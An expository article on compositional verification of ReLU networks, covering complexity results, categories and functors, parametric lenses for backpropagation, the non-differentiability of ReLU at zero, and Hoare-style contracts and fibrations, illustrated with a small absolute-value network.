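# Category theory and lenses for compositional verification of neural networks

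## Neural networks as composed parts, and what it means to verify them

A neural network is a function made of simpler functions, its layers, applied in sequence. Verifying a network means proving that its outputs meet a stated requirement for every input in a stated range. Compositional verification tries to build that proof from separate proofs about the parts, so it needs rules for when a fact about the parts carries over to the whole. Category theory, which Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced in the 1940s for work in algebraic topology, is a general mathematics of composition and provides a language for such rules. One of its constructions is the lens, a pair of maps, one carrying data forward and the other carrying a response backward.

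Proving a program correct part by part is as old as program verification. In 1949 Alan Turing proved a small factorial program correct by splitting it into single instructions, proving a lemma for each and combining the lemmas. Albarghouthi (2021) describes this proof in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* and expects proofs about neural networks to follow the same pattern.

### Layers, weights and a running example

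*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer with m inputs and n outputs as a triple (A, b, f), where A is an n × m matrix of weights, b is a vector of n biases, and f is an activation function. The layer maps an input vector x to f(Ax + b), and each of its n outputs is a neuron. Training adjusts the weights and biases. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers in which each layer has as many outputs as the next has inputs. The network's function is the composite of its layers' functions.

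The running example is the network N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which has two layers:

- The first layer, f, maps x to (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)). Its weights are 1 and −1 and its biases are zero.
- The second layer, g, maps (u, v) to u + v. Its weights are 1 and 1, its bias is zero, and its activation function is the identity.

For the input 3, the first layer outputs (3, 0) and the second outputs 3. For the input −2, the first layer outputs (0, 2) and the second outputs 2. At most one of the two middle values is non-zero for any input, and N(x) = |x|.

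N is easy to read because someone chose its weights by hand. Trained weights are rarely as easy to read. Bollig compares two networks of the same shape, with two inputs and three hidden neurons. One has only the weights 0, 1 and −1, and it computes the larger of its inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It gives 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93), but about 10.06 on (−10, −20), where the larger input is −10. A tester who tried only the first three pairs might well conclude that this network approximates the maximum too.

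### The verification problem

Testing runs a network on finitely many inputs. It can expose a fault but cannot rule one out, because even a short interval contains infinitely many numbers. Verifying a network means determining whether its outputs lie in a set Q for every input in a set P. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) define the problem this way in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, and note that P and Q are usually balls or sets defined by linear constraints. For example, N maps every x in P = [−1, 1] to an output in Q = [0, 1]. The proof has two cases: the output is x when x ≥ 0 and −x when x < 0.

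For many tasks, nobody can write a P and Q that capture full correctness. If we could define "picture of a cat" mathematically, for example, we would not need a network to recognize one. In practice, P and Q therefore express narrower properties, and two of these are much more common than the rest.

The first is robustness, which means that a small change to an input should not change the decision. If each input coordinate may move by at most ε, then P is a box around a data point and Q is the set of outputs that lead to the same decision. Suppose a program labels x "large" when N(x) > 0.5. At x = 0.8, the label is robust for ε = 0.2 because N stays between 0.6 and 1. It is not robust for ε = 0.4 because x = 0.4 gets the other label.

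The second is the safety of a controller, a component that picks an action based on the current state of a physical process. In Albarghouthi's example, a collision-avoidance network should turn an aircraft right if an intruder approaches from the left. That requirement concerns one pass through the network. Other requirements concern the network and the process together over many steps, such as that a robot never enter a dangerous part of a plant.

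*Fast and Complete* (2020) reduces most such questions to whether f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in a set C by merging the requirement into the last layer. For example, to check whether N(x) ≤ 1, one changes the second layer's weights to −1 and −1 and its bias to 1, so that the network computes 1 − N(x). A nonnegative lower bound on the output then proves the property. On [−1, 1] the true minimum of 1 − N(x) is 0, so the property holds, but a method that can only establish a lower bound of −0.3 fails to prove it, even though that bound is correct.

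A method is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it can certify everything that is true. The method with the bound −0.3 may be sound, but it is not complete. Complete verifiers work on the exact problem, while incomplete verifiers replace it with an easier one that has looser bounds, and run in polynomial time.

Bollig shows how to state the exact problem in logic, layer by layer. For N, the formula is "there exist u and v such that u = ReLU(x), v = ReLU(−x) and y = u + v". Each ReLU equation becomes a choice between two linear cases (for u = ReLU(x), either x ≤ 0 and u = 0, or x > 0 and u = x). The formula for a composite network joins the formulas of its layers and uses "there exist" to quantify the values passed between them. The translation takes polynomial time, and an algorithm can decide whether any resulting formula is true. The heavy computation comes after the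 translation, when a solver has to treat the joined formula as one problem.

### Why checking the whole network is expensive

Every ReLU is either on or off. Once all of these choices are fixed, the network is affine and linear programming can handle it, but n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. N has two neurons, and of their four combinations one never occurs and another occurs only at x = 0. Large networks can have too many combinations to check one by one. The 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex proved the problem NP-complete for ReLU networks by a reduction from 3-SAT, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) recounts. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of clauses with at most three literals each. The search for a violating input is therefore among the hardest problems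 whose solutions are quick to check, and complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case.

*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard (the counterpart of NP-hard for questions about every input) even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. N has that shape, and is easy to verify only because it has a single input. Froese and colleagues show how the difficulty depends on the number of inputs. A network with ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n neurons in each hidden layer can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) affine pieces, which for two layers and one input grows only in proportion to n. They also prove that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no algorithm can confine the faster-than-polynomial growth in running time to a factor that depends on d alone.

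*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that adding a little noise to the weights does not eliminate the hard cases of exact verification. The difficulty also depends on the arithmetic. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports that, for networks that compute with finite-width numbers, as real hardware does, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer found the problem PSPACE-complete for specifications over bit vectors. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger.

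Loops make things worse. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a ReLU block B that is only four neurons wide and receives its own output as its next input. They ask whether any starting point in one box can reach another box. The answer depends on how the question limits the number of steps T:

| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One pass through the network | NP-complete |
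| T in unary (one mark per step) | NP-complete |
| T in binary | NEXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

About twenty binary digits can specify a million steps, so the result depends on how the number of steps is written. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and no algorithm is correct on every instance of an undecidable problem.

The proof makes B simulate a Turing machine. Two of B's four coordinates store the machine's tape and state in base-4 digits, with only the digits 1 and 3 allowed on the tape, and a third is scratch space. Most points of the starting box encode no valid tape, and no continuous function can usefully correct them, because any continuous map from a box into the valid encodings is constant. The simulation therefore sets a permanent error flag in the fourth coordinate as soon as it reads a forbidden digit.

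This result bears directly on controllers, because the states that a controller and its process can reach after k steps come from applying one map k times. But it is a worst-case result, and Bournez and colleagues say that it does not by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks. Their construction also stretches distances, multiplying a coordinate by 4 at every tape shift. They believe, but have not yet proved, that blocks that never stretch distances avoid the two hardest levels.

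Some of the more precise claims about the running time of verification no longer have support, because they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT requires time exponential in n. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that these run in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n. Verification is still NP-hard, since that result rests on reductions between problems and does not depend on the hypothesis, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

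The claim by Froese and colleagues that enumerating the affine pieces is essentially the best possible method has lost support, as has a bound in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) on the time needed to approximate robustness. Some of this may be recoverable under other assumptions. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old bounds hold in slightly weaker form under a hypothesis from 1990. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) describes another substitute assumption, about the search for k mutually connected points in a graph. Froese and colleagues start from a problem of this kind and keep the number of network inputs proportional to k, so their bound for two-layer networks should follow from that assumption too.

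*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of the type it analyses give no speedup on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, so they do not make any verifier faster for now.

### Categories, functors and parallel composition

If checking a whole network at once takes too much computation, we can check its parts and join the results. The basic setting for joining is a category, which has objects, arrows from one object to another, and a rule for composing two arrows when the first ends where the second begins. Composition must be associative, so that h∘(g∘f) = (h∘g)∘f, and every object must have an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged.

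For networks, the objects are the spaces ℝ, ℝ², ℝ³ and so on, and the arrows are the functions between them. The first layer of N is an arrow f: ℝ → ℝ², the second is g: ℝ² → ℝ, and N = g∘f. The composite f∘f is undefined because f outputs two numbers but accepts only one. Because composition is associative, an engineer can split a deep network into blocks at any layer boundary without changing what it computes.

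A second category has the same objects, but its arrows are lists of layers with matching dimensions. Composition concatenates lists, and the identity is the empty list. The two categories differ because different lists can compute the same function. For example, adding a layer to N that returns its input unchanged gives a longer list that still computes the absolute value.

A functor is a translation from one category to another that preserves identities and composition, so that F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f). One example sends each list of layers to the function it computes. Another, more relevant to verification, sends each space to the collection of its subsets, and each function φ to the map that takes a set P to its set of outputs φ(P). For N and the interval [−1, 1], the first layer gives an L-shaped set, the points (u, 0) and (0, v) with u and v between 0 and 1. The second layer sends this set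 to [0, 1]. Because the functor preserves composition, pushing sets through one layer at a time gives the exact output set. However, exact sets can break into exponentially many pieces as the network grows. Practical tools use simpler sets instead, which preserve composition only up to an inequality.

Components can also be composed in parallel. The parallel composite φ⊗ψ takes a pair (x, y) to (φ(x), ψ(y)), and neither component affects the other. If φ and ψ are layers, φ⊗ψ is a layer whose weight matrix has one block for φ, one block for ψ and zeros elsewhere. For example, the first layer of N maps x to (x, −x) and then applies ReLU⊗ReLU. Parallel and sequential composition satisfy the interchange law, (φ₂⊗ψ₂)∘(φ₁⊗ψ₁) = (φ₂∘φ₁)⊗(ψ₂∘ψ₁), so building two chains and placing them in parallel gives the same result as building the parallel pairs first and then chaining them. A category with a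 parallel operation that obeys this and a few related laws is a monoidal category. Neither sequential nor parallel composition feeds an output back to an earlier input, so loops need further structure.

### Which properties of the layers become properties of N?

The central question of compositional verification is whether a property of the parts carries over to the whole. Even for N, the answer depends on the property. Both f and g are continuous, so N is too. But although the second layer, g, can output any real number, N never outputs a negative one, because f gives g only pairs without negative entries.

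Symmetry behaves differently from the earlier properties. N(−x) = N(x) holds for every x because the two layers have different properties: replacing x by −x swaps the two outputs of f, and the output of g does not depend on the order of its inputs.

Bounds are the most troublesome case. For x in [−1, 1], both u and v lie between 0 and 1. From those ranges alone, we can conclude only that u + v ≤ 2, although N never exceeds 1 on this interval. A contract pairs an assumption about a component's input with a guarantee about its output. If the guarantee for f gives only a separate range for each output, it is too weak to prove N(x) ≤ 1 from contracts for f and g. It must also rule out pairs such as (1, 1), for instance by stating that, for every input, at least one of its two outputs is zero.

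## Lenses, and what they prove about training

The functions composed so far carry data one way, from a network's input to its output. Training also requires comparing the output with the correct answer and working backward from the difference to find how each weight should change. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for this, goes through the layers in reverse order. A lens pairs a layer with its part of the backward calculation.

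### A forward map and a backward map

A lens from (A, A′) to (B, B′) consists of two maps:

- a forward map f: A → B
- a backward map f♯: A × B′ → A′

In training, A and B contain values, while A′ and B′ contain gradients or changes for those values. The backward map takes the original input a as well as the response b′, because a function's slope usually depends on the input.

Suppose that another lens (g, g♯) goes from (B, B′) to (C, C′). The forward map of the composite is g∘f. Its backward map has to produce an element of A′ from an input a and a response c′. The map g♯ accepts c′ but also needs an element of B, and the only one available is f(a). This gives b′ = g♯(f(a), c′), which f♯ turns into an element of A′. The composition rule is therefore

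(a, c′) ↦ f♯(a, g♯(f(a), c′)).

The identity lens passes values forward and responses back unchanged. Composing (f, f♯), (g, g♯) and a third lens (h, h♯) gives the same backward map, f♯(a, g♯(f(a), h♯(g(f(a)), d′))), under either bracketing, so composition is associative and lenses form a category.

For the network N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|, the second layer's backward map copies its response, so g♯((u, v), c′) = (c′, c′). The first layer's backward map sends (b₁, b₂) to b₁ if x > 0 and to −b₂ if x < 0. With the response 1, the composite returns 1 at x = 3 and −1 at x = −2, which are the slopes of |x| at those points.

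The composition rule determines what a composite computes but not how much work it takes. In a chain of 100 layers, a literal implementation of the backward map performs 99 forward layer evaluations if the layers are grouped one way and 4,950 if they are grouped the other way, with the same result. *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis by Gavranović (2024), describes this as a trade-off between time and memory, since a program can either store intermediate values or recompute them.

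Lenses in database research have the same shape but obey extra laws. The forward map "get" extracts a view from a record s, such as a customer's phone number, and the backward map "put" writes a new view v into the record. A well-behaved lens satisfies get(put(s, v)) = v, so reading returns what was just written, and put(s, get(s)) = s, so writing back an unchanged view changes nothing. Many authors also require a later write to override an earlier one. Lenses for training need not obey any of these laws. For the function f(x) = 2x, for example, the backward map multiplies a gradient by 2, so put(s, 1) = 2, but get(2) = 4 instead of 1. The laws also make little sense for training, because the backward map returns a gradient and not a new input.

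The "logit lens" of interpretability research is unrelated to the lenses of category theory. It is a technique for reading a language model's intermediate activations by applying the model's output layer to them.

### Weights as extra inputs

Training changes a network's weights, so a description of training has to include them. *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) represents them with the Para construction. In Para, an arrow from A to B is a pair (P, f), where P is a space of parameters and f is a map P × A → B. The composite of (P, f) and (Q, g) has parameter space P × Q and maps (p, q, a) to g(q, f(p, a)).

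Applying Para to lenses gives parametric lenses. A parametric lens has a forward map f: P × A → B and a backward map f♯: P × A × B′ → P′ × A′, which returns a change for the parameters as well as one for the input. For a composite, the backward calculation runs as follows:

1. Compute the middle value b = f(p, a).
2. Compute (q′, b′) = g♯(q, b, c′), which gives the change q′ for the later component's weights.
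3. Compute (p′, a′) = f♯(p, a, b′), which gives the change p′ for the earlier component's weights.

A network with two weights shows the rule at work. Its first component computes h = ReLU(wx) and its second computes y = vh. Take w = 2, x = 3 and v = 0.5. Going forward, wx = 6, so h = 6 and y = 3. Now let the gradient at the output be 1:

- The second component returns the gradient h = 6 for v and the gradient v = 0.5 for h.
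- The ReLU is on, because wx is positive, so it passes 0.5 back unchanged.
- The first component returns 0.5 · x = 1.5 for w and 0.5 · w = 1 for x.

Raising w from 2 to 2.01 raises the output from 3 to 3.015. This increase is 1.5 times the change in w, which confirms the middle figure.

The same rules cover weights that several parts of a network share, as in convolutional networks. Sharing a weight means copying it in the forward pass, and the backward map of copying is addition, so the gradients from all the places that use the weight add up.

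### Loss, learning rate and optimiser as lenses

A gradient is not yet a training step. The remaining ingredients are a loss, which measures the error, a learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and an optimiser, which applies the change. Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses*, an extended version of the 2021 paper, describe each of them as a lens too:

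| Component | Forward map | Backward map |
|---|---|---|
| Model | weights and input to prediction y | response to changes for weights and input |
| Quadratic loss, with the correct answer t as its parameter | (t, y) ↦ ½(y − t)² | (t, y, α) ↦ (α(t − y), α(y − t)) |
| Learning rate | discards the loss | returns the constant −ε |
| Basic optimiser | p ↦ p | (p, p′) ↦ p + p′ |

The learning rate closes the chain because its lens ends in a one-point space and turns the forward flow into a backward one. The optimiser is a reparametrisation, a lens on the parameter side of the model that replaces one parameter space with another. It converts a change p′ into a new weight.

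Suppose the correct answer for x = 3 is 1, and let ε = 0.01. The network outputs 3, so the loss is 2. The learning rate returns −0.01, and the loss turns this into −0.01 · (3 − 1) = −0.02. The model multiplies its earlier gradients by this number, which gives −0.12 for v and −0.03 for w. The optimiser adds them to the old weights, so v becomes 0.38 and w becomes 1.97. The network now outputs about 2.25, and the loss falls to about 0.78.

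This step also produced a change of −0.02 for the input x, which ordinary training discards. Deep dreaming, which alters an image until a classifier responds strongly to it, keeps the change to the input and discards the changes to the weights. Cruttwell and colleagues describe this as moving the optimiser from the weights to the input.

More elaborate optimisers carry a state. Nesterov momentum stores the previous change s, and its forward map passes p + γs to the network instead of the current parameters p, where γ is a fixed number. Optimisers also compose in parallel. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces data and a discriminator scores it, and the parallel optimiser adjusts one to reduce the loss and the other to increase it.

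The framework also covers Boolean circuits, where a gradient consists of bits. Gavranović explains that each bit indicates whether flipping a value would have improved the outcome. Cruttwell and colleagues built a Python library based on lens composition. On the standard task of recognising handwritten digits, a model built with it was about as accurate as the same model in Keras, a widely used library. This is evidence that the lens description fits practice, but not that it leads to better networks.

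### From "Backprop as Functor" to parametric lenses

Treating training as composition predates parametric lenses. In *Backprop as Functor*, Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017) asked whether a learning algorithm for functions A → B and another for functions B → C can be combined into one for functions A → C. A parametrised function with an update rule is not enough for this, because the training data for the whole are pairs (a, c), while the update rule for the first part needs a target in B, which nothing supplies.

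They therefore added a request function r: P × A × B → A, which returns an input that would have worked better. For quadratic error, it subtracts the gradient from the actual input. In the example, the second component received h = 6 and output 3, but should have output 1, so its request is 6 − (3 − 1) · 0.5 = 5. The first component then trains on the pair (3, 5). Its error is ½(6 − 5)², whose derivative with respect to w is 3, so a step of size 0.01 moves w from 2 to 1.97, the same value as before.

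Their main theorem turns this agreement into a functor from differentiable parametrised functions to learning algorithms. It requires an error function e(x, y) for which ∂e/∂x is invertible in y, because the request function has to turn a gradient back into a target. Cross-entropy, a common loss for classifiers, does not quite meet this condition, since its derivative does not exist at 0 and 1. Cruttwell and colleagues remove the condition by making the loss a separate lens. The model then passes back changes instead of targets, so it doesn't need the inverse.

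Cruttwell and colleagues also correct an error in the theorem. The 2017 paper treats two parametrised functions as the same if a differentiable bijection relates their parameters, but gradient descent can update them differently. If w = 10u, for example, the starting point w = 2 becomes u = 0.2, and the gradient grows from 3 to 30. A step of size 0.01 then takes u to −0.1, which corresponds to w = −1, whereas the same step in w gives 1.97. The later framework keeps track of reparametrisations.

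The distinction matters for fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model, because many methods reparametrise the model's weights. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats such a reparametrisation as a lens. Its forward half determines which weights the method can reach, and its backward half determines how training moves among them. If w = 10u, for example, training u can still reach every w, but each step in w is 100 times as long as it would be if w were trained directly.

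*Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (Spivak, 2026) derives gradient descent from a general construction for systems that adapt. Backpropagation is again the backward half of a lens. The same construction applies to particles joined by springs. The same diagram yields a discrete wave equation if the state includes momentum, and a discrete heat equation if it includes only position. These results extend lenses to more kinds of system, but they still concern how a system updates, not whether its behaviour meets a specification.

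### What functoriality proves

For a smooth map f, the reverse derivative R[f](x, v) is J(x)ᵀv, where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x and ᵀ denotes its transpose. The pair (f, R[f]) is a lens. Call it 𝐑(f). The theorem behind the framework is that 𝐑 is a functor:

𝐑(g∘f) = 𝐑(g)∘𝐑(f).

Differentiating two components f and g and composing the resulting lenses gives the same lens as differentiating g∘f. The forward halves agree trivially, and the backward halves agree by the chain rule, R[g∘f](x, v) = R[f](x, R[g](f(x), v)), which is the composition rule for lenses applied to derivatives. Differentiation is therefore a functor, and applying Para to it extends the result to components with weights.

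The equation holds for every depth, every input and every value of the weights. Once a programmer has checked the derivative of each basic operation, they therefore don't need to check the derivative of each new network. *TorchLean* (2026), a project that formalises neural networks in the proof language Lean, has a machine-checked argument of this kind, but leaves the points where a function has no derivative as a separate problem.

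The argument does not depend on real numbers. Cockett, Cruttwell and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse derivative categories*, list seven axioms for an abstract operation R:

1. The reverse derivative of a sum is the sum of the reverse derivatives.
2. R[f](x, v) is additive in v.
3. The identity passes v back unchanged, and a map that selects one of two inputs passes back v for that input and zero for the other.
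4. If two maps share an input, their responses add up.
5. The chain rule holds.
6. R[f](x, v) is linear in v, in a sense that the derivative itself defines.
7. The order of mixed partial derivatives does not matter.

Smooth maps satisfy the reverse derivative axioms, and so do polynomials, including those over two elements that represent Boolean circuits. Cockett and colleagues show that a reverse derivative always yields a forward derivative, which predicts how a change in the input affects the output. The converse fails because getting a reverse derivative from a forward one requires an abstract counterpart of transposing a matrix.

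Cruttwell and colleagues point out that training, as defined above, needs only the first five axioms. The other two concern second derivatives, and Gavranović suggests that they might become important in future work on proving properties of learning systems.

### The trouble with ReLU at zero

ReLU has slope 0 below zero, slope 1 above zero and no derivative at zero, so it is not smooth. The theorem for smooth maps therefore does not strictly cover the network in the worked example. The calculation was still correct because ReLU is smooth around 6.

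One might hope to choose some slope r at zero and carry on. No choice works:

- ReLU(ReLU(t)) equals ReLU(t), so the chain rule requires r² = r, and r is 0 or 1.
- ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) equals t, so the sum and chain rules require 2r = 1, and r is ½.

Hence no reverse derivative on a category of functions that contains ReLU can satisfy even the first five axioms.

Software returns a value for the derivative of ReLU at zero, even though the derivative doesn't exist there. Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, found that TensorFlow returns 0 for the derivative of ReLU(t) at zero but 1 for ReLU(−t) + t, which is the same function. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives a function that is always 0, with a reported derivative of 1 at zero. Subtracting that function from t gives the identity, with a reported derivative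 of 0 at zero. Bolte and Pauwels prove that no nontrivial operator on functions can both account for all the outputs of automatic differentiation and include TensorFlow's choice for ReLU.

Automatic differentiation acts on programs, which correspond to lists of layers rather than to the functions those lists compute. Differentiating layer by layer is compatible with joining lists, but at a kink, two lists that compute the same function can give different results. Cruttwell and colleagues include ReLU by adding a step function to a category they build from basic operations and equations between them, and they take the slope at zero to be 0. In such a category, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) and t have to be different arrows, although they agree on every number, because their derivatives at zero are 0 and 1.

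Mathematicians have an older substitute for the derivative, the Clarke subdifferential, which collects the limits of nearby slopes and fills in the values between them. For ReLU at zero, it is the interval [0, 1]. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) notes that its chain rule holds only as an inclusion. The set computed from a function's parts can therefore be larger than the subdifferential of the whole function. For the zero function above, the subdifferential is {0}, but subtracting the two intervals gives [−1, 1], which contains the incorrect reported derivative of 1.

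Conservative fields, introduced by Bolte and Pauwels, fit the software better. They are set-valued derivatives that satisfy a chain rule along curves. *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) describes them as a rigorous justification for automatic differentiation on a broad class of non-smooth problems. They agree with the true gradient almost everywhere for the functions they cover (*Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects*, 2025).

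For training, that is usually enough. Bolte and Pauwels prove that stochastic gradient descent from a random starting point avoids the false stationary points with probability one. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) recounts a related result, that the value chosen for ReLU's derivative at zero almost surely does not affect training in exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers, however, so a ReLU's input can be exactly zero. A verifier also has to cover every input in its range, including those that a random input would almost surely miss.

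### Correct gradients in an unsafe network

Even where every derivative exists, functoriality does not certify behaviour. Recall the requirement that an aircraft turn right when an intruder approaches from the left. Let x > 0 mean that the intruder is on the left, with larger values for a closer one, and let y > 0 mean a right turn. Two controllers use the network from the worked example:

| | Safe controller | Unsafe controller |
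|---|---|---|
| Weights | w = 2, v = 0.5 | w = 2, v = −0.5 |
| Output for x > 0 | y = x, a right turn | y = −x, a left turn |
| Gradients for v, w and x at x = 3 | 6, 1.5 and 1 | 6, −1.5 and −1 |

All six gradients are correct. The two controllers are the same parametric lens with different weights, and the functor equation holds for both. Since one controller violates the requirement for every x > 0, the requirement cannot follow from that equation. A gradient describes the slope at one input, but a proof of safety has to use the actual weights and cover all the relevant inputs. Researchers on software and control systems have used lenses to carry contracts instead of gradients.

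Correct gradients can make a safe controller unsafe. Suppose the training data wrongly label x = 3 with the output −3. Starting from the safe weights with the quadratic loss and ε = 0.01, one step reduces the output from 3 to about 0.80. A second step on the same example reduces it to about −0.44, and the controller now turns left for every x > 0. Both steps follow the rules for composing parametric lenses exactly. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not require a learning algorithm to approach the intended function, even when the training data are correct.

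## When a property of the parts becomes a property of the whole

A category can include contracts if its objects carry the assumptions and guarantees. Each object is then a pair (X, P), where X is a set and P is a predicate, a condition that each element of X may or may not meet. *Codensity Lifting of Monads and its Dual* (2018) describes such a pair as a set of values with a specification of the good ones. An arrow from (X, P) to (Y, Q) is a function f: X → Y that sends good inputs to good outputs, meaning that P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)) for every x in X.

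*Type refinement and monoidal closed bifibrations* (Melliès and Zeilberger, 2013) illustrates this category with the function that squares an integer. Squaring is an arrow from the non-zero integers to the non-negative ones, but not from the non-negative integers to the non-zero ones, because 0² = 0. A postcondition about sequences of integers would make no sense for squaring, which returns a single integer, and software can reject such a contract without examining what the function computes.

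### Composition is Hoare's sequencing rule

Suppose f is an arrow from (X, P) to (Y, Q) and g is an arrow from (Y, Q) to (Z, R). If P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds, and therefore R(g(f(x))) holds. So g∘f is an arrow from (X, P) to (Z, R).

Programmers know this as the sequencing rule of Hoare logic, a system for proving programs correct that Tony Hoare published in 1969. Its statements, called Hoare triples and written {P} c {Q}, mean that if P holds before the program c runs, Q holds when it finishes. The sequencing rule derives {P} c₁; c₂ {R} from {P} c₁ {Q} and {Q} c₂ {R}. Melliès and Zeilberger point out that this rule is exactly composition in a category of predicates. *A General Framework for Sound and Complete Floyd-Hoare Logics* (2008) derives all of Hoare's 1969 rules, including the one for while loops, from a single functor.

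One component's guarantee rarely matches the next component's assumption exactly, but it only has to imply that assumption. Whenever Q implies Q′, the identity function is an arrow from (Y, Q) to (Y, Q′), so it can be placed between the two components. For example, if f guarantees u + v ≤ 1 and g assumes only u + v ≤ 3, the two contracts still compose.

A functor from this category to sets and functions forgets the predicates, sending (X, P) to X and each arrow to its underlying function. Because the functor preserves composition, a composite proof is about the same function that the joined components compute. *Fibered Separation Logic* (Li, Doenges and Azevedo de Amorim, 2026) proves that functors of this kind are faithful, meaning they never send two different arrows between the same objects to the same arrow. The category therefore records whether a function meets a given contract and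 nothing else about the proof.

The functor 𝐑 for reverse derivatives gives every smooth map its lens automatically. But no such functor gives every function the contract an engineer needs, because a function satisfies many contracts and the engineer has to choose among them.

### Weakest preconditions and fibrations

Given a function f: X → Y and a postcondition Q, the weakest precondition f\*Q is the set of all x for which f(x) satisfies Q. The function meets the contract with precondition P and postcondition Q exactly when P is contained in f\*Q. For a composite,

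(g∘f)\*R = f\*(g\*R),

so a verifier can start with the requirement on the network's output and pull it back through one layer at a time.

A fibration is a functor for which such pullbacks always exist. Let p be a functor from a category of specified objects to a category of plain ones. It is a fibration if, for every plain arrow f: X → Y and every specification Q on Y, there is a specification f\*Q on X with two properties:

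- f is an arrow from (X, f\*Q) to (Y, Q).
- If h is a plain arrow into X and f∘h meets a contract with postcondition Q, then h meets the contract with the same precondition and postcondition f\*Q, in exactly one way that composes with f to give the original proof.

The second property makes f\*Q the best choice, because any proof about a longer program that ends in f can pass through f\*Q. For sets and predicates, this property reduces to the definition of the weakest precondition.

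Predicates can also move forward through f. The strongest postcondition of P is f(P), the set of outputs that f produces from inputs in P. f(P) ⊆ Q is equivalent to P ⊆ f\*Q. The functor that pushes sets of inputs through a network computes strongest postconditions. Melliès and Zeilberger call a functor with both the backward and forward constructions a bifibration.

### Which middle statement proves N(x) ≤ 1?

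In the network N, the first layer f outputs (u, v) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) and the second layer g adds u and v. Proving N(x) ≤ 1 on [−1, 1] from contracts for the layers requires an intermediate condition M on (u, v) that f guarantees for every x in [−1, 1] and that implies u + v ≤ 1.

Pulling the requirement back through g gives the half-plane u + v ≤ 1. Pulling that back through f gives the interval [−1, 1], so the bound holds on this interval and nowhere else. In the forward direction, f sends [−1, 1] to an L-shaped set. A middle statement proves the bound exactly when it contains this set and lies inside the half-plane.

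| Middle statement | What it proves about N on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|
| u and v lie in [0, 1] | 0 ≤ N(x) ≤ 2 |
| u, v ≥ 0 and u + v ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ N(x) ≤ 1 |
| u + v ≤ 1 (weakest precondition of g) | N(x) ≤ 1, with no lower bound |
| (u, v) lies on the L (strongest postcondition of f) | 0 ≤ N(x) ≤ 1 |

All four proofs are sound. The square in the top row contains the impossible pair (1, 1), and the triangle in the next row leaves it out.

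Treating the two neurons separately gives the square. Contracts compose in parallel as well as in sequence. If φ takes P to Q and ψ takes P′ to Q′, then φ⊗ψ takes P × P′ to Q × Q′. The first layer applies ReLU⊗ReLU to (x, −x), whose entries both lie in [−1, 1]. ReLU maps that interval to [0, 1], so the parallel rule gives the square [0, 1] × [0, 1]. The rule does not use the fact that one entry is the negative of the other. Proving the triangle requires considering both neurons together. Verifiers that track a separate interval for each neuron also lose the relationships between neurons at every layer.

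The sequencing rule is complete as well as sound if any set may serve as the middle statement. Any true property of g∘f can then be proved by using either the strongest postcondition of f or the weakest precondition of g as the middle statement. In deep networks, the size of these exact sets is an obstacle, so a useful middle statement has to be simple enough to check and precise enough to prove the requirement. Some verifiers search for one automatically.

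### Pulling back a loss

Training also carries an evaluation of the output back to the input. In *Neural Nets via Forward State Transformation and Backward Loss Transformation*, Jacobs and Sprunger (2018) treat a loss function as a predicate whose values are real numbers instead of true and false. Pulling a loss L back along a network F gives L∘F, which assigns to each input x the loss of the output F(x).

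The training example has two components, h = ReLU(2x) and y = 0.5h, and the loss ½(y − 1)². Pulling the loss back along the second component gives ½(0.5h − 1)², and pulling that back along the first gives ½(ReLU(x) − 1)². At x = 3, where h = 6 and y = 3, all three losses equal 2. Backpropagation pulls back the derivative of the loss, which Jacobs and Sprunger named the "erosion". At the same point, the derivatives are 2 with respect to y, 1 with respect to h and 2 with respect to x. Pulling back the loss and then differentiating gives the same result as differentiating first and then pulling back the erosion.

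Jacobs and Sprunger use this to prove again that backpropagation is a functor. They also check the method on a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Their results match those of a well-known online tutorial except for the biases, which the tutorial leaves unchanged. They cover layers composed in sequence and leave parallel composition to future work.

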